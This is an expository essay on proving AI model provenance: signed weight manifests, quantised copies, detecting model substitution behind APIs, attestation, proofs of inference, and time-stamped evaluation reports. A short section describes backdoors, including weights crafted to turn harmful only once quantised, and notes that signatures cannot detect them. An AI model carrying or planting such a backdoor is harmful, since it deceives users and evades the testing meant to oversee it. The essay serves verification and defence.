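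The fees should be small next to the cost of training a model. A manifest is a short text file, so each release needs one seal and one time stamp, however large the weights are. Setting up and maintaining the sealing process costs more. Example Labs must pass an identity check, protect another key, renew the certificate, and connect an automated release process to a certified device or a remote signing service. It also takes on a legal burden that it could otherwise leave with its customers. A developer has little reason to volunteer for that, so the demand would more likely come from buyers such as hospitals and public bodies, which could require the seal in their contracts.

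The legal benefit applies only within the European Union, since eIDAS does not bind American courts. Many model publishers are private individuals, who would need a qualified signature instead of a seal.

### Copies with new hashes

Many people run a quantised copy of a model rather than the files the developer signed. Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits, often about four instead of sixteen, so that the model fits on a laptop. It also changes every hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies.

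Whoever quantises a model can sign the resulting copy, but that signature doesn't connect it to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest quantiser can also validly sign a sabotaged copy. They propose that quantisers publish everything they used, so that anyone can repeat the conversion and compare hashes. Linux developers have made this work for ordinary programs, and more than 96 per cent of the packages in one version of Debian can now be rebuilt exactly.

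Models are much harder to reproduce than software. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantised models on Hugging Face, and none recorded the environment the quantiser ran in. In 148 of them, the weights and calibration data were available, so only the environment record was missing.

The environment matters because of rounding. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 is 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves 0. A calculator that does both operations in one step and rounds only at the end gives 0.0001. Some processors combine the operations this way and others don't. During quantisation, these differences can change the scale chosen for a whole block of weights, so two honest conversions can produce different files. The difference hardly affects quality. In one comparison, a standard measure of how well the model predicts text changed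 by 0.06 per cent, which was within the noise.

Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only what the model pages disclosed, and seven on a common type of PC processor once they added the rounding setting and the exact precision of each part of the model. The calibration data, which the quantiser uses to determine which weights matter most, had to be the publisher's own file. When they recomputed it from the same text, 141 of the 335 parts of one model differed. A useful signed statement about a quantised copy would therefore give the hash of the original weights, the hash of the calibration file, the precision of each part, and the version and build settings of the quantiser.

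Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on additional data, is harder to check by repetition because the data may be private, and repeating the training is expensive and unlikely to give identical weights. Customers have to rely on a signed statement from whoever did it. CoSAI calls the resulting trail of statements signature chaining. If Example Labs signs a model, a clinic fine-tunes it and a volunteer quantises the clinic's version, the clinic and the volunteer would each sign a statement containing the hashes of the model they started from and the one they produced. Each party could also seal its statement. Sharif has submitted a similar proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, with signatures for the training data, the full-precision weights and the quantised weights.

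Such trails would help when someone finds a fault in a widely used model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 136 models already flagged as vulnerable had served as the base for 419 others. Links between models are now mostly voluntary and unsigned. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that 29.6 per cent of 1.92 million Hugging Face models named a base model. Some of the rest were trained from scratch, so the share that failed to name a base model is unknown.

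Where no statement exists, the weights may provide evidence of a model's origin. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a score for whether one model descends from another, based on patterns that survive common kinds of further training. The score could expose a developer who hides this origin, but it is statistical evidence for an expert to present and is less exact than a matching hash.

Each change to a model also requires hashing and signing it again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that on CPUs this work grows in proportion to the model's size, and proposes doing it on the GPUs that already run the model.

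### Backdoors and safety

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model to appear only under particular conditions. If the backdoor was there when the developer signed the model, the signature is valid and every hash matches. CoSAI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and recommends combining signing with testing.

Repeating the conversion does not close this gap either. Researchers have shown that an attacker can prepare full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantises them. An honest quantiser would then produce the harmful copy, and anyone who repeated the conversion would get the same file. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect such attacks. A customer would have to test the quantised copy itself, because the signed original could pass every test.

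All these checks also require the model's files, so customers of an online service need some other evidence of what is running on the operator's machines.

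## Proving which model answers behind an API

A company that uses a hosted model sends requests to the provider's API, the interface through which programs use an online service, and gets text back, so it has no model files to compare with a signed manifest. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller model or a quantised copy, dropping the start of a long conversation or cutting the model's hidden reasoning short. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) argues that customers cannot notice any of this from the text alone if the provider does it only occasionally.

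*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) uses the term "model substitution" for covertly running a different model from the one the customer pays for. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses "dilution" for replacing only some of the answers.

A provider can also change the service without changing the model. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) defines a model's identity by its weights, architecture and training history. By that definition, two services with the same weights run the same model, even if different hidden instructions make them behave differently. Developers describe their models in documents called model cards, but these have no cryptographic link to the model that is running.

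### What tests of hosted models found

Most evidence of model substitution concerns resellers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the developers do not offer them. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models at each of three services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest.

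In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two services advertised GPT-5, but the closest match was GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In four of the 11 cases, the closest match was a larger or newer model from the same company, which a provider trying to save money has little reason to serve. LLMmap may confuse closely related models. Zhang and colleagues also ran it on services they had set up themselves, where it wrongly flagged 3 per cent of honest services and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce about one false positive, so chance does not explain 11 mismatches. But the test covered only three kinds of substitution, and the error rates for other models could be higher.

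A match does not guarantee the same service either. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, yet the model scored about 37 per cent on a set of medical exam questions there, against 84 per cent through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which offer many companies' models through one API. They first asked 24 models 55 questions, 12 times each, through the developers' own APIs. They trained a classifier for each model on the answers, using features such as correctness, length and the number of reasoning steps. They then asked the same questions five times through the gateways, which gave 275 responses per model. The table shows the share of these responses that the classifiers attributed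 to the advertised model.

| Advertised model | Gateways tested | Developer's own API | Lowest gateway | Highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 98% | 47% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 97% | 13% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 96% | 55% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 6 | 97% | 58% | 97% |

A share of 13 per cent is hard to reconcile with honest service. Shares of 70 or 80 per cent are more ambiguous, because a gateway's hidden instructions or settings might make a genuine model harder to recognise. Lin and colleagues anonymised the gateways, so customers cannot use the results to choose one.

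Both studies used the developer's own API as the reference, so they could detect a reseller substituting a different model, but not a developer doing the same.

### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

If a model's weights are public, an auditor can run a genuine copy and compare the API's outputs with it. But honest providers also differ from one another, because they choose how randomly the model picks its words (the temperature), discourage repetition, or add default instructions, mostly without saying so.

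Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with this by measuring how surprising each answer is to the genuine model. Suppose that at every point in an answer the model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and two others 1/4 each. The surprise of a word is the number of halvings in its probability, so it is 1 for the likely word and 2 for the others, and the average is 1.5. A 100-word answer should then have a total surprise of about 150, with a standard deviation of 5. If 70 of its words are the rarer ones, the total is 30 × 1 + 70 × 2 = 170, and the answer's score is

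$z = \frac{170 - 150}{5} = 4$

An audit has three steps:

1. The auditor sends perhaps 200 ordinary requests and scores every answer with the genuine model.
2. A program finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero. This absorbs most honest differences in settings, because they shift all the answers together.
3. The program counts the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than honest settings would produce, the auditor flags the provider. The limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200 in the four set-ups tested.

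Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 apparently honest services for two open models. No service had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent in simulated audits. When a substitute model wrote a tenth of the answers, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of models and settings. An audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

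The audit was least reliable at detecting the previous release of the same model. In one combination, the audit detected it at most 7 per cent of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. Four-bit quantised copies also passed the audit when the answers were short.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares each answer from the API with a set of answers from a genuine local copy of the model. The test's requests look like normal use, so a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise the auditor and send it only genuine answers. Zhu and colleagues reported better detection than earlier methods, but Mei and colleagues' adapted version of the test caught no provider that replaced a tenth of the answers. The results probably differ because Mei and colleagues required every test to tolerate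 a wide range of honest settings.

Outsiders can run such tests without the provider's cooperation, but the tests work on batches of answers and cannot show which model wrote a particular one. When a model's weights are secret, outsiders also have no genuine copy to compare with.

### A signature on each response

A provider could instead sign every answer. Sharif's individual draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in March 2026, sets out what the signatures would cover. When the provider deploys a model, it signs a record containing the model's name, the hash of the weights, a report from the hardware and the public key for checking the server's answers. For each response, the server signs a second record containing the model's name and version, the time, a sequence number, a random value used only once, and hashes of the weights, the request and the answer.

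The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. The draft recommends accepting only signatures from the last 300 seconds or so, and customers must also reject a random value they have already seen. Both rules stop someone from passing off an old answer as a new one. Signing takes little computation, since an ordinary processor core can make thousands of such signatures a second.

This would help considerably against the resellers described above. If Example Labs signed its answers, a gateway's customer could check that the text came from Example Labs unaltered. An answer from a cheaper model substituted by the gateway would have no valid signature from the company. If the gateway had added its own instructions, the hash of the request would not match what the customer sent, but merely reformatting the request would cause the same mismatch.

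The signature gives much less protection against Example Labs itself, because nothing forces a server to use the weights whose hash it signs. It would still help a customer who had other evidence that the model had been swapped, such as a failed statistical test, because the company could not deny having named the model.

The draft's rules for keys would weaken that evidence over time. After replacing a key, the provider keeps publishing the old one for a recommended 30 days and then moves it to its own archive. A customer who sues two years later would need a saved copy of the key and proof that it came from the provider. Customers must also reject every answer signed with a revoked key, so a provider could disown an answer by revoking the key. A qualified seal is safer against this because its validity depends on whether the certificate was valid when the company made the seal.

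The draft has no official standing. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and the task force allows such drafts to be cited only as work in progress. The March version was set to expire on 2 October 2026.

### Remote attestation

The hardware report in Sharif's scheme is meant to show that the server really uses the weights it names. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. For a hosted model, the parts could fit together like this:

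1. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area, here the program that runs the model.
2. That program hashes the weights as it loads them and creates a key pair.
3. The processor signs a report containing the hash of the program, the hash of the weights and the new public key.
4. The customer checks that the report traces back to the chip maker, and compares both hashes with the expected ones.
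5. The program signs each answer with its new key.

Requesting a report from the processor for every answer would be slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the program hashes the weights once, at startup, and one hardware report covers a whole batch of answers. Later signatures use an ordinary key that the hardware has already attested, which is much faster.

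The chip attests which program is running, and the program reports a hash of the weights. The program could report one hash and run another model, so the customer needs to know what the program does. *Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore assumes a server whose source code is entirely public, while the weights stay secret. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) adds that the program's hash identifies known good code only if someone has audited the source and others can rebuild exactly the same program from it. Otherwise the customer learns only that the provider runs a particular program, which might misreport the model.

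The customer also needs to know which weights hash belongs to the advertised model. A developer can publish that hash under its seal without publishing the weights. For open models, the signed manifest already contains it.

Only providers with suitable hardware can offer this. Several generations of NVIDIA's GPUs support it, but according to Song, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do not. Customers must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. Researchers have published attacks that break the protection of such hardware, and the provider, whose honesty is in question, has the easiest physical access to the machines.

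### Proofs of the computation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which is a short value, such as a hash, that binds it to those weights. It then supplies a proof with each answer that the committed weights produce that answer from the request. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights.

That is possible because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. The Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds described a quick check for such products in the 1970s. Suppose a provider says that

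$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\10&8\end{pmatrix}$

The customer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5, and multiplies both sides by them. On the left, the second matrix turns (1, 5) into (2, 11), and the first matrix turns that into (24, 50). On the right, the claimed product also turns (1, 5) into (24, 50), so the claim passes. If the provider had changed the 8 to a 9, the right side would give (24, 55) and the check would fail. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the textbook multiplication takes about 69 billion steps and the check takes about 50 million.

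Modern proof systems use more elaborate methods of this kind, so the customer doesn't need to see the matrices. Producing the proof still takes a lot of computation. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works on a model with 400 billion parameters, keeps the weights secret and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. By default, each proof covers only one token, roughly a word, at the end of a 1,024-token passage, according to *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). An optional setting covers every token to a looser standard.

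Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole answer, including the model's random choices. On one GPU, it proved a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The proof cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. It takes up 135 megabytes, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Each proof also leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them. For now, Sable suits auditors of open models better than customers of closed ones.

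Both systems produce proofs for a slightly different model from the one providers normally run. Results on ordinary servers vary with rounding, the same problem that makes quantised copies hard to reproduce, and with which requests are processed together. A proof needs one exact result, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in 86.3 per cent of positions. Two other models lost at most 1.7 percentage points in tests of general knowledge and school mathematics after conversion. A provider that wants such proofs has to run the whole-number version for its customers.

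Song proposes leaving the normal server as it is and checking random samples of its work. The proof covers 105 samples from each of three groups, 315 in all. If half of the work in a group were wrong, the chance that every sample missed it would be $2^{-105}$. Even a provider that tried $2^{64}$ times to get a lucky draw would succeed with a probability of about $2^{-41}$. However, with Song's default settings, a provider could falsify just under half of the work in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much proving work. Song has tested the system mainly on small models.

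*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also uses sampling. The provider commits to the model's internal values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a few of them, while zkLLM, an earlier full proof system, needs 388 seconds for a model with seven billion parameters. The newer method is faster because it gives a weaker guarantee, which assumes that the internal values of different models are easy to tell apart, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptography.

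Anyone can check a full proof, so a trust service adds little to it. The provider needs to sign only the statement that a certain commitment belongs to the model it sells under a certain name, and one qualified seal per model would cover that.

### The parallel with remote signing

Qualified remote signing services have already solved a related problem. When someone signs a contract from a phone, the private key may be in a certified device at the provider's data centre. The person relying on the signature never sees that device, but has to trust that the signer activated it, not an employee of the provider.

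eIDAS allows only a qualified provider to hold such a key for someone else, and the signer must keep sole control of it. European standards for these servers set out how. The signer logs in, normally with two factors such as a password and a phone. The signing command ties together that login, the hash of the document and the signer's key. A certified module inside the protected hardware checks the combination before it lets the key sign. Someone who intercepted the command could not use it to sign a different document.

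A server that attests AI answers would need a similar module to bind the hash of the weights, the request and the answer together before using the key. The law would allow this, because an automated system can apply a company's seal without a person approving each answer.

A model would be harder for the module to check than a human signer, though. A signer has a password and a phone that other people lack, and can dispute a signature they never made. A model has no secret of its own, because anyone with a copy of the weights can load them, so the module has to observe the weights in use. The laboratory would therefore also have to certify the program that runs the model. A signing module does one small job and rarely changes, while providers often update the software that runs their models. Each update would change the program's hash and might need a new assessment. Certification under eIDAS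 currently covers only the device that holds the key.

### One seal for a million responses

Qualified seals are too slow and expensive to apply to each answer from a busy service. The provider can hash all the answers from a given period into a tree, like those in Certificate Transparency logs, and seal only the root. A million is just under $2^{20}$, so proving that one of a million answers is in the tree takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes.

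The table assumes a service that gives a million answers an hour and, purely for illustration, a price of one cent per seal.

| One seal every | Answers per seal | Hashes per proof | Size of proof | Seals per day | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes | 24 | €0.24 |
| Minute | 16,667 | 15 | 480 bytes | 1,440 | €14.40 |
| Second | 278 | 9 | 288 bytes | 86,400 | €864 |

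Sealing every answer separately would cost €240,000 a day at the same price. With hourly seals, a customer may wait up to an hour for proof. Until then, the ordinary signature from Sharif's scheme could cover the answer. One seal a minute seems a reasonable compromise for most uses.

Each entry should contain everything in the signed record for that answer, plus a long random number. Without that number, a customer who received a neighbouring entry's hash as part of a proof could guess short answers such as "yes" or "no", hash each guess and see which one matched. The entry can also include the hash of a hardware report or a cryptographic proof. If the seal has a qualified time stamp, it then establishes when the provider held that evidence.

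In court, Article 35 would apply to the root, because that is what the company sealed. The link from the root to a single answer can be checked by calculation, but ordinary validation software for qualified seals doesn't do this, so the customer might still need an expert. The provider could make this easier by sealing a short document that states the root, the period it covers and the method for checking an entry.

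A provider could also leave an embarrassing answer out of the tree. The customer would find out only by asking for the 20 hashes, and should ask while the provider's ordinary signature on the answer is still easy to check.

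## Sealing and time-stamping evaluation results

Few customers check individual answers, and most compare models by test scores, which often come from the developers themselves. A tester can put a qualified seal on its report, but readers also need time stamps to tell whether the tester fixed its method before seeing the results and whether the seal existed before something went wrong at its issuer.

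### How a time stamp works

The usual method is a protocol called RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001) specified in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*. Suppose an invented testing company, Sample Evaluations, has finished a report on a model from Example Labs:

1. Sample Evaluations hashes the report on its own computer.
2. It sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, with the name of the hash function and preferably a large random number that it uses only once.
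3. The authority checks that it knows the hash function, that the function is strong enough and that the hash has the right length.
4. The authority creates a token containing the hash, the time, a serial number and the random number, and signs the token with a key it uses only for time stamps.
5. Sample Evaluations checks the signature and the authority's certificate, and compares the hash and the random number with the ones it sent.

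Anyone who has the report and the token can later hash the report and compare the result with the hash in the token. The random number reveals when an old reply is passed off as a new one. The authority never sees the report, so it cannot leak or judge its contents. The protocol forbids the authority from naming the requester in the token. A time stamp therefore shows that the report existed by a certain time, but the reader needs a seal to learn whose report it is.

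Article 42 of eIDAS, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 42 Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps* (2024), sets the conditions for a qualified time stamp. The stamp must bind the date to the data so that nobody could reasonably change the data unnoticed. It must use an accurate clock linked to Coordinated Universal Time. The provider must sign the stamp with an advanced signature or seal, or use an equivalent method.

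A provider that follows the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) must keep its signing key in a device certified to at least EAL4, though an American standard also counts until the end of 2030. Estonia's flawed cards had a higher rating than EAL4, so the certificate doesn't guarantee a sound key. The provider must also use algorithms from ENISA's published list, scan its network for weaknesses every quarter and test its defences with a simulated attack every year. Each qualified token contains a marker declaring it qualified. An impostor could copy the marker, so a careful reader also looks up the provider on the trusted list.

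### A study that fixed its plan in advance

A study from August 2026 shows how much time stamps can prove. In *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM…*, Panossian (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 the same psychological theories, written as prose or as labelled instructions, to test whether the instructions would lead the two models to write programs that behaved more alike. Panossian preregistered the study, fixing the hypothesis, tests and success criteria before seeing any data. Researchers who choose these afterwards can often find something that looks like success.

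Panossian hashed the written plan and the software into one bundle and had it time-stamped at 17:33 UTC on 7 August. The bundle named a random number that the American standards institute NIST would publish at 19:28. Panossian then hashed that number together with the hash of the bundle, and the first 16 bits of the result decided which format went where in each of the study's 16 blocks. Nobody could have adjusted the plan to suit the draw, because the number did not exist when the authority stamped the plan. Changing the plan afterwards would also have changed the draw.

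Panossian then hashed and time-stamped the complete set of 320 requests before sending any of them, and did the same with the results. The plan required both stages of the study to succeed. The first stage failed, and Panossian time-stamped that result almost eight hours before analysing the second, so no second-stage result could have changed the verdict on the hypothesis.

The study used both an RFC 3161 token from a commercial authority and OpenTimestamps, a free system in which public servers collect hashes and record them in the Bitcoin blockchain. Of 76 OpenTimestamps proofs, 71 had reached Bitcoin when Panossian checked, and the other five dated from that day. The two kinds of time stamp fail in different ways, because an RFC 3161 token depends on the authority's key and a Bitcoin record depends on a ledger that nobody in the study controlled. The Bitcoin record is not a qualified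 time stamp, so Article 41 of eIDAS does not require a court to presume that its date is accurate.

These stamps prove the order of the files Panossian disclosed but, as Panossian acknowledges, they cannot prove that a dishonest experimenter made no other requests to the models. The provider does not publicly sign its responses, and the service treated a repeated request as a new one. Signed answers, as in Sharif's scheme, would show that the published answers were genuine but would not reveal unpublished ones. To reveal those, the provider would have to certify how many requests the account had made, and even then a dishonest experimenter could open a second account.

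Panossian time-stamped four such bundles for the study and abandoned the first three. A software fault stopped the first, and the computer went to sleep during the second. In the third, the models answered all 320 requests before a check found that the next program could not run. Panossian says that nobody computed a result from those answers. Each new bundle included a stamped record of the previous failure, so anyone who reads the fourth learns about the other three. A researcher could have left out one of these records, and no time stamp would have revealed the omission.

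### What a sealed report leaves open

Panossian's time-stamped bundles are not eIDAS seals, and the stamps do not show who made the bundles. If Sample Evaluations adds a qualified seal to its report and has both the report and the seal time-stamped, a reader can establish that the company sealed the report by the stated date. The table lists the main remaining questions.

| Question | Why the seal does not answer it | What would help |
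|---|---|---|
| Which model did the company test? | It may know only the name the service gave it | A hash of the weights, from attested hardware or a proof |
| Did it leave out any runs? | The seal covers only what the report contains | A plan stamped beforehand and an outside record of runs |
| Did it score the answers correctly? | The score is the company's own statement | Stored answers that others can score again |
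| Does the test measure what it claims? | This depends on the design of the test | Criticism and repetition by other researchers |

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, by Brömme (2026), offers a simple measure of missing records. Divide the number of expected events that have a record by the number expected. If Sample Evaluations planned 12 runs and its archive holds 9, the coverage is

$C = \frac{9}{12} = 0.75$

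The total of 12 runs must come from a plan written independently of the archive. Someone who counted only the archived runs would get 9/9 and not notice that three were missing. A time-stamped plan fixes the total at 12, but a thirteenth run that nobody planned or recorded would leave the ratio unchanged.

A seal cannot show whether a test is a good one. Panossian measured one of the main outcomes in two ways, both fixed in the plan, and required at least 0.15 on each. In the second stage, one method gave 0.517 and the other 0.069, and Panossian could not say which was closer to the truth. The preregistration could not establish whether either method was sound, but it was still useful, because a researcher free to choose afterwards could have reported only the 0.517.

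A seal also preserves mistakes. One of Panossian's released files contains the incorrect statement that three samples "timed out against the provider". A program on Panossian's own computer had actually timed out while checking stored time stamps. Other records contain the file's hash, so correcting the statement would have broken their links to it. Panossian left the error in place and published the correction separately. Testing companies will need to do the same, and to seal and date each correction and make it easy to find from the original.

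### Running the test in attested hardware

A tester can show which model it examined by running the whole test in a protected area of a processor, using the remote attestation described in the previous section. The program there hashes the weights, the questions and its own results. *Attestable Audit* proposes a design of this kind. The test can run without showing the tester the weights or the developer the questions, which the developer might otherwise use for training.

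If the hash of the weights matches the one Example Labs published for its commercial model, a reader who trusts the chip maker and the audited code knows that the score belongs to that model. Because the test requires no cryptographic proof, the model's size is limited mainly by the memory and speed of the protected hardware. Brömme notes that attestation and outside observers can raise confidence in the records but cannot establish that nothing happened elsewhere. Example Labs could run the test privately ten times, change the model after each run, and let Sample Evaluations attest only the last version.

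### Proving a score

With cryptographic proofs, a verifier doesn't have to trust the chip. At Sable's reported cost and speed, a test of 1,000 requests of 4,096 tokens each to a model with 32 billion parameters would cost about $64 and occupy one GPU for about 26 hours. The proofs would take up 135 gigabytes, and checking them would take one processor core a little over five hours. That is affordable for an important evaluation.

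It is less suitable for a secret model, because two runs of a 10,000-question test would exceed the roughly 19,000 proofs that are enough to reveal the weights. The score would apply to the commercial service only if the company sold the whole-number version of the model.

FlashProve keeps the weights secret, even for a model with 400 billion parameters. By default it proves one token at the end of a passage, which suits a multiple-choice test if the model immediately answers with a single letter. A thousand such proofs would take up about 19 gigabytes. But many models now reason at length before they answer. The proof would show that the model outputs "B" after a given stretch of reasoning, but not that the model wrote the reasoning. Someone could write correct reasoning by hand and obtain valid proofs of a perfect score. FlashProve's looser setting, which covers every token, would make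 this harder.

Scores vary with a model's random choices, so a developer can run a test many times and publish the best result. Proofs do not prevent this. Panossian's use of a public random number suggests a remedy. If the tester time-stamps its plan and takes the randomness for the test from a number published later, each plan has only one valid result. A developer could still time-stamp twenty plans and reveal only the one with the best result, so testers would also have to enter every plan in a public register before the number is published.

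### Evidence records for AI agents

Many evaluations now test agents, which search files, run programs and send messages for hours. Their scores depend on thousands of recorded steps. Several proposals for logging what agents do in real use could also protect these records.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*, by Kao (2026), describes a signed record that has the same size whatever happened. The program hashes each aspect of an event separately, such as the input, the output, the model and its settings, and optionally a hardware attestation. With eight fields and 32-byte hashes, each record would take up 256 bytes plus a signature. An observer cannot guess from its size whether it concerns a short note or a medical scan. Each record also enters a running hash:

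$\ell_j = H(\ell_{j-1} \,\|\, e_j)$

Here $e_j$ is the new record and $\ell_{j-1}$ is the hash so far. Changing, removing or reordering any earlier record changes every later hash. Kao proves that, if the hash and signature methods are sound, nobody can forge a record or make one record fit two events. The proofs don't cover events that nobody recorded. An operator could also keep two logs with different endings and show each to a different auditor, so someone outside has to time-stamp the latest hash.

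*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) addresses missing records by logging in a separate program that sits between the agent and its tools. The tools accept connections only from that program. Before an agent acts, the program checks a signed mandate that specifies which tools the agent may use, within what limits and on whose behalf. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks a person, and logs the decision. The program regularly gets an RFC 3161 time stamp for the log. Racioppi plans to switch to qualified time stamps, which would give each time-stamped checkpoint of the log a legal presumption of integrity.

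The system is still under construction and has no measured results. Racioppi acknowledges that a dishonest operator could delete records before the next time stamp. Stamping more often shortens this window but costs more. Brömme recommends separating the people or programs that keep the evidence from those whose work it documents. For an evaluation, this means that neither the developer nor the team running the test should control the log alone.

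### A seal from March and a break-in in June

Suppose Sample Evaluations seals its report on 10 March 2027 with a certificate from a qualified provider. On 14 June the provider discovers that an intruder has been able to issue certificates in any name, as happened at DigiNotar, and the next day it revokes every certificate it has issued. Whether readers can still rely on the seal depends on the time stamp and on when the break-in began.

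| Circumstances | Can a reader still rely on the seal? |
|---|---|
| The intruder entered on 20 May, and a different provider stamped the seal on 10 March | Yes. The seal is older than the break-in |
| The intruder entered on 20 May, and nobody stamped the seal | Not on its own. The intruder could have made it in June and written a March date |
| The intruder entered on 20 May, and the March stamp covers the report but not the seal | Not on its own. The report is old, but the seal may be new |
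| The intruder entered on 20 May and could also use the key that stamped the seal | Only if other records confirm the stamp |
| The intruder entered in February, or nobody can tell when | Not on its own. The seal existed in March, but the intruder could have made it |

The third case is easy to overlook. Adams and colleagues recommend sending the time-stamping authority a hash of the signature itself within minutes or hours of signing. A program later checks that the time stamp covers the signature, that the certificate was within its validity period at the stamped time, and that any revocation came after that time. In the first case, the seal passes because 10 March is before 15 June.

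The same program would also accept the seal if the intruder had entered in February, because it compares the date of the stamp with the date of revocation and has no information about the break-in. Someone has to supply that information, for instance by marking the certificate as untrustworthy from February. In court, the other side could present the investigators' findings as evidence against the seal.

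To guard against a stolen time-stamping key, Adams and colleagues suggest keeping an audit trail of every token the authority has issued, or getting stamps from two authorities. A thief can produce tokens with any date but cannot add them to a trail that someone else holds. Panossian's Bitcoin records would serve the same purpose.

Sample Evaluations could also seal the report again in June with a certificate from another provider. A March time stamp on the report would show that the text had not changed since then. Resealing works if the company still exists and stands by its findings. If it regretted the report, it could refuse, and the reader would then depend on the original seal and its time stamp.

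### Renewing time stamps

A time stamp is itself a signature, so it can be trusted only while the authority's key and algorithms are secure. Adams and colleagues advise stamping an old time-stamp token again before the key expires or mathematicians or faster computers break the algorithms. If an authority stamped a report in 2027 with a key that should be safe until 2037, an archive could have the report, the seal, the token and the revocation records stamped together in 2035. The new stamp shows that the old token existed before anyone could forge it. The archive has to repeat this for as long as it keeps the report, and if it misses a renewal, a later stamp cannot make up for it.

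If the hash function is weakening, the archive must also hash the original report again. For example, the toy hash from the first section gives 26 for "OK", so a stamp on 26 seems to prove that "OK" existed. Then someone notices that "KO" also gives 26. If the archive had stamped only the old token again, a forger could still swap the two messages. Suppose the archive had instead switched, before anyone noticed, to a hash that multiplies each letter's number by its position. "OK" would give 15 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 37, and "KO" would give 11 × 1 + 15 × 2 = 41. A new stamp covering both 37 and the old token would then expose the swap.

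An authority that closes without losing its key should revoke its certificate and state the reason, so that its older tokens remain valid. If it gives no reason, the protocol treats every token it ever signed as invalid. Certificates can also expire soon after use. The one behind Panossian's random number was due to expire on 4 September 2026, four weeks after the draw, so later readers need evidence that it was valid in August.

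Most testing companies will not want to manage this for decades, but qualified archives can do it for them. Under the European Commission's archiving rules (EUR-Lex), these archives should use qualified services for the time stamps that attest their evidence. The Commission has also set standards for services that preserve qualified signatures and seals.

### Who should sign, and who is liable

Sample Evaluations should seal the report because it ran the test, and a seal from the developer, Example Labs, would not stop Example Labs from editing the result before sealing it. But if Sample Evaluations tested the model through an online service, it cannot know whether the service ran the model that Example Labs sells. Only Example Labs knows that, so it should seal a separate statement that gives the hash of the weights it supplied for the test and the name of the product that uses them. If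 both companies sealed one joint report, each would appear to vouch for facts it could not check.

Separate statements also make it easier to assign blame. Suppose a hospital buys the model because of its score, then learns that Example Labs supplied a stronger model for the test. The testing company's report was accurate about what it tested, but the sealed statement from Example Labs was false. Because of the seal, the hospital can show that Example Labs made that statement without having to prove who wrote an email or a web page. If the testing company had miscounted the answers, its seal would tie it to the error.

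eIDAS does not make either company pay. Its Article 13, on EUR-Lex, covers only trust service providers. The time-stamping authority could be liable for a wrong time, but not for a wrong score in a report it never saw. A claim against Example Labs or Sample Evaluations would rest on a contract or on national law. The hospital probably has a contract with the developer and none with the tester, and countries differ on when someone who relied on a careless report can sue its author. Buyers who want that protection could require the testing company to accept liability to them in writing.

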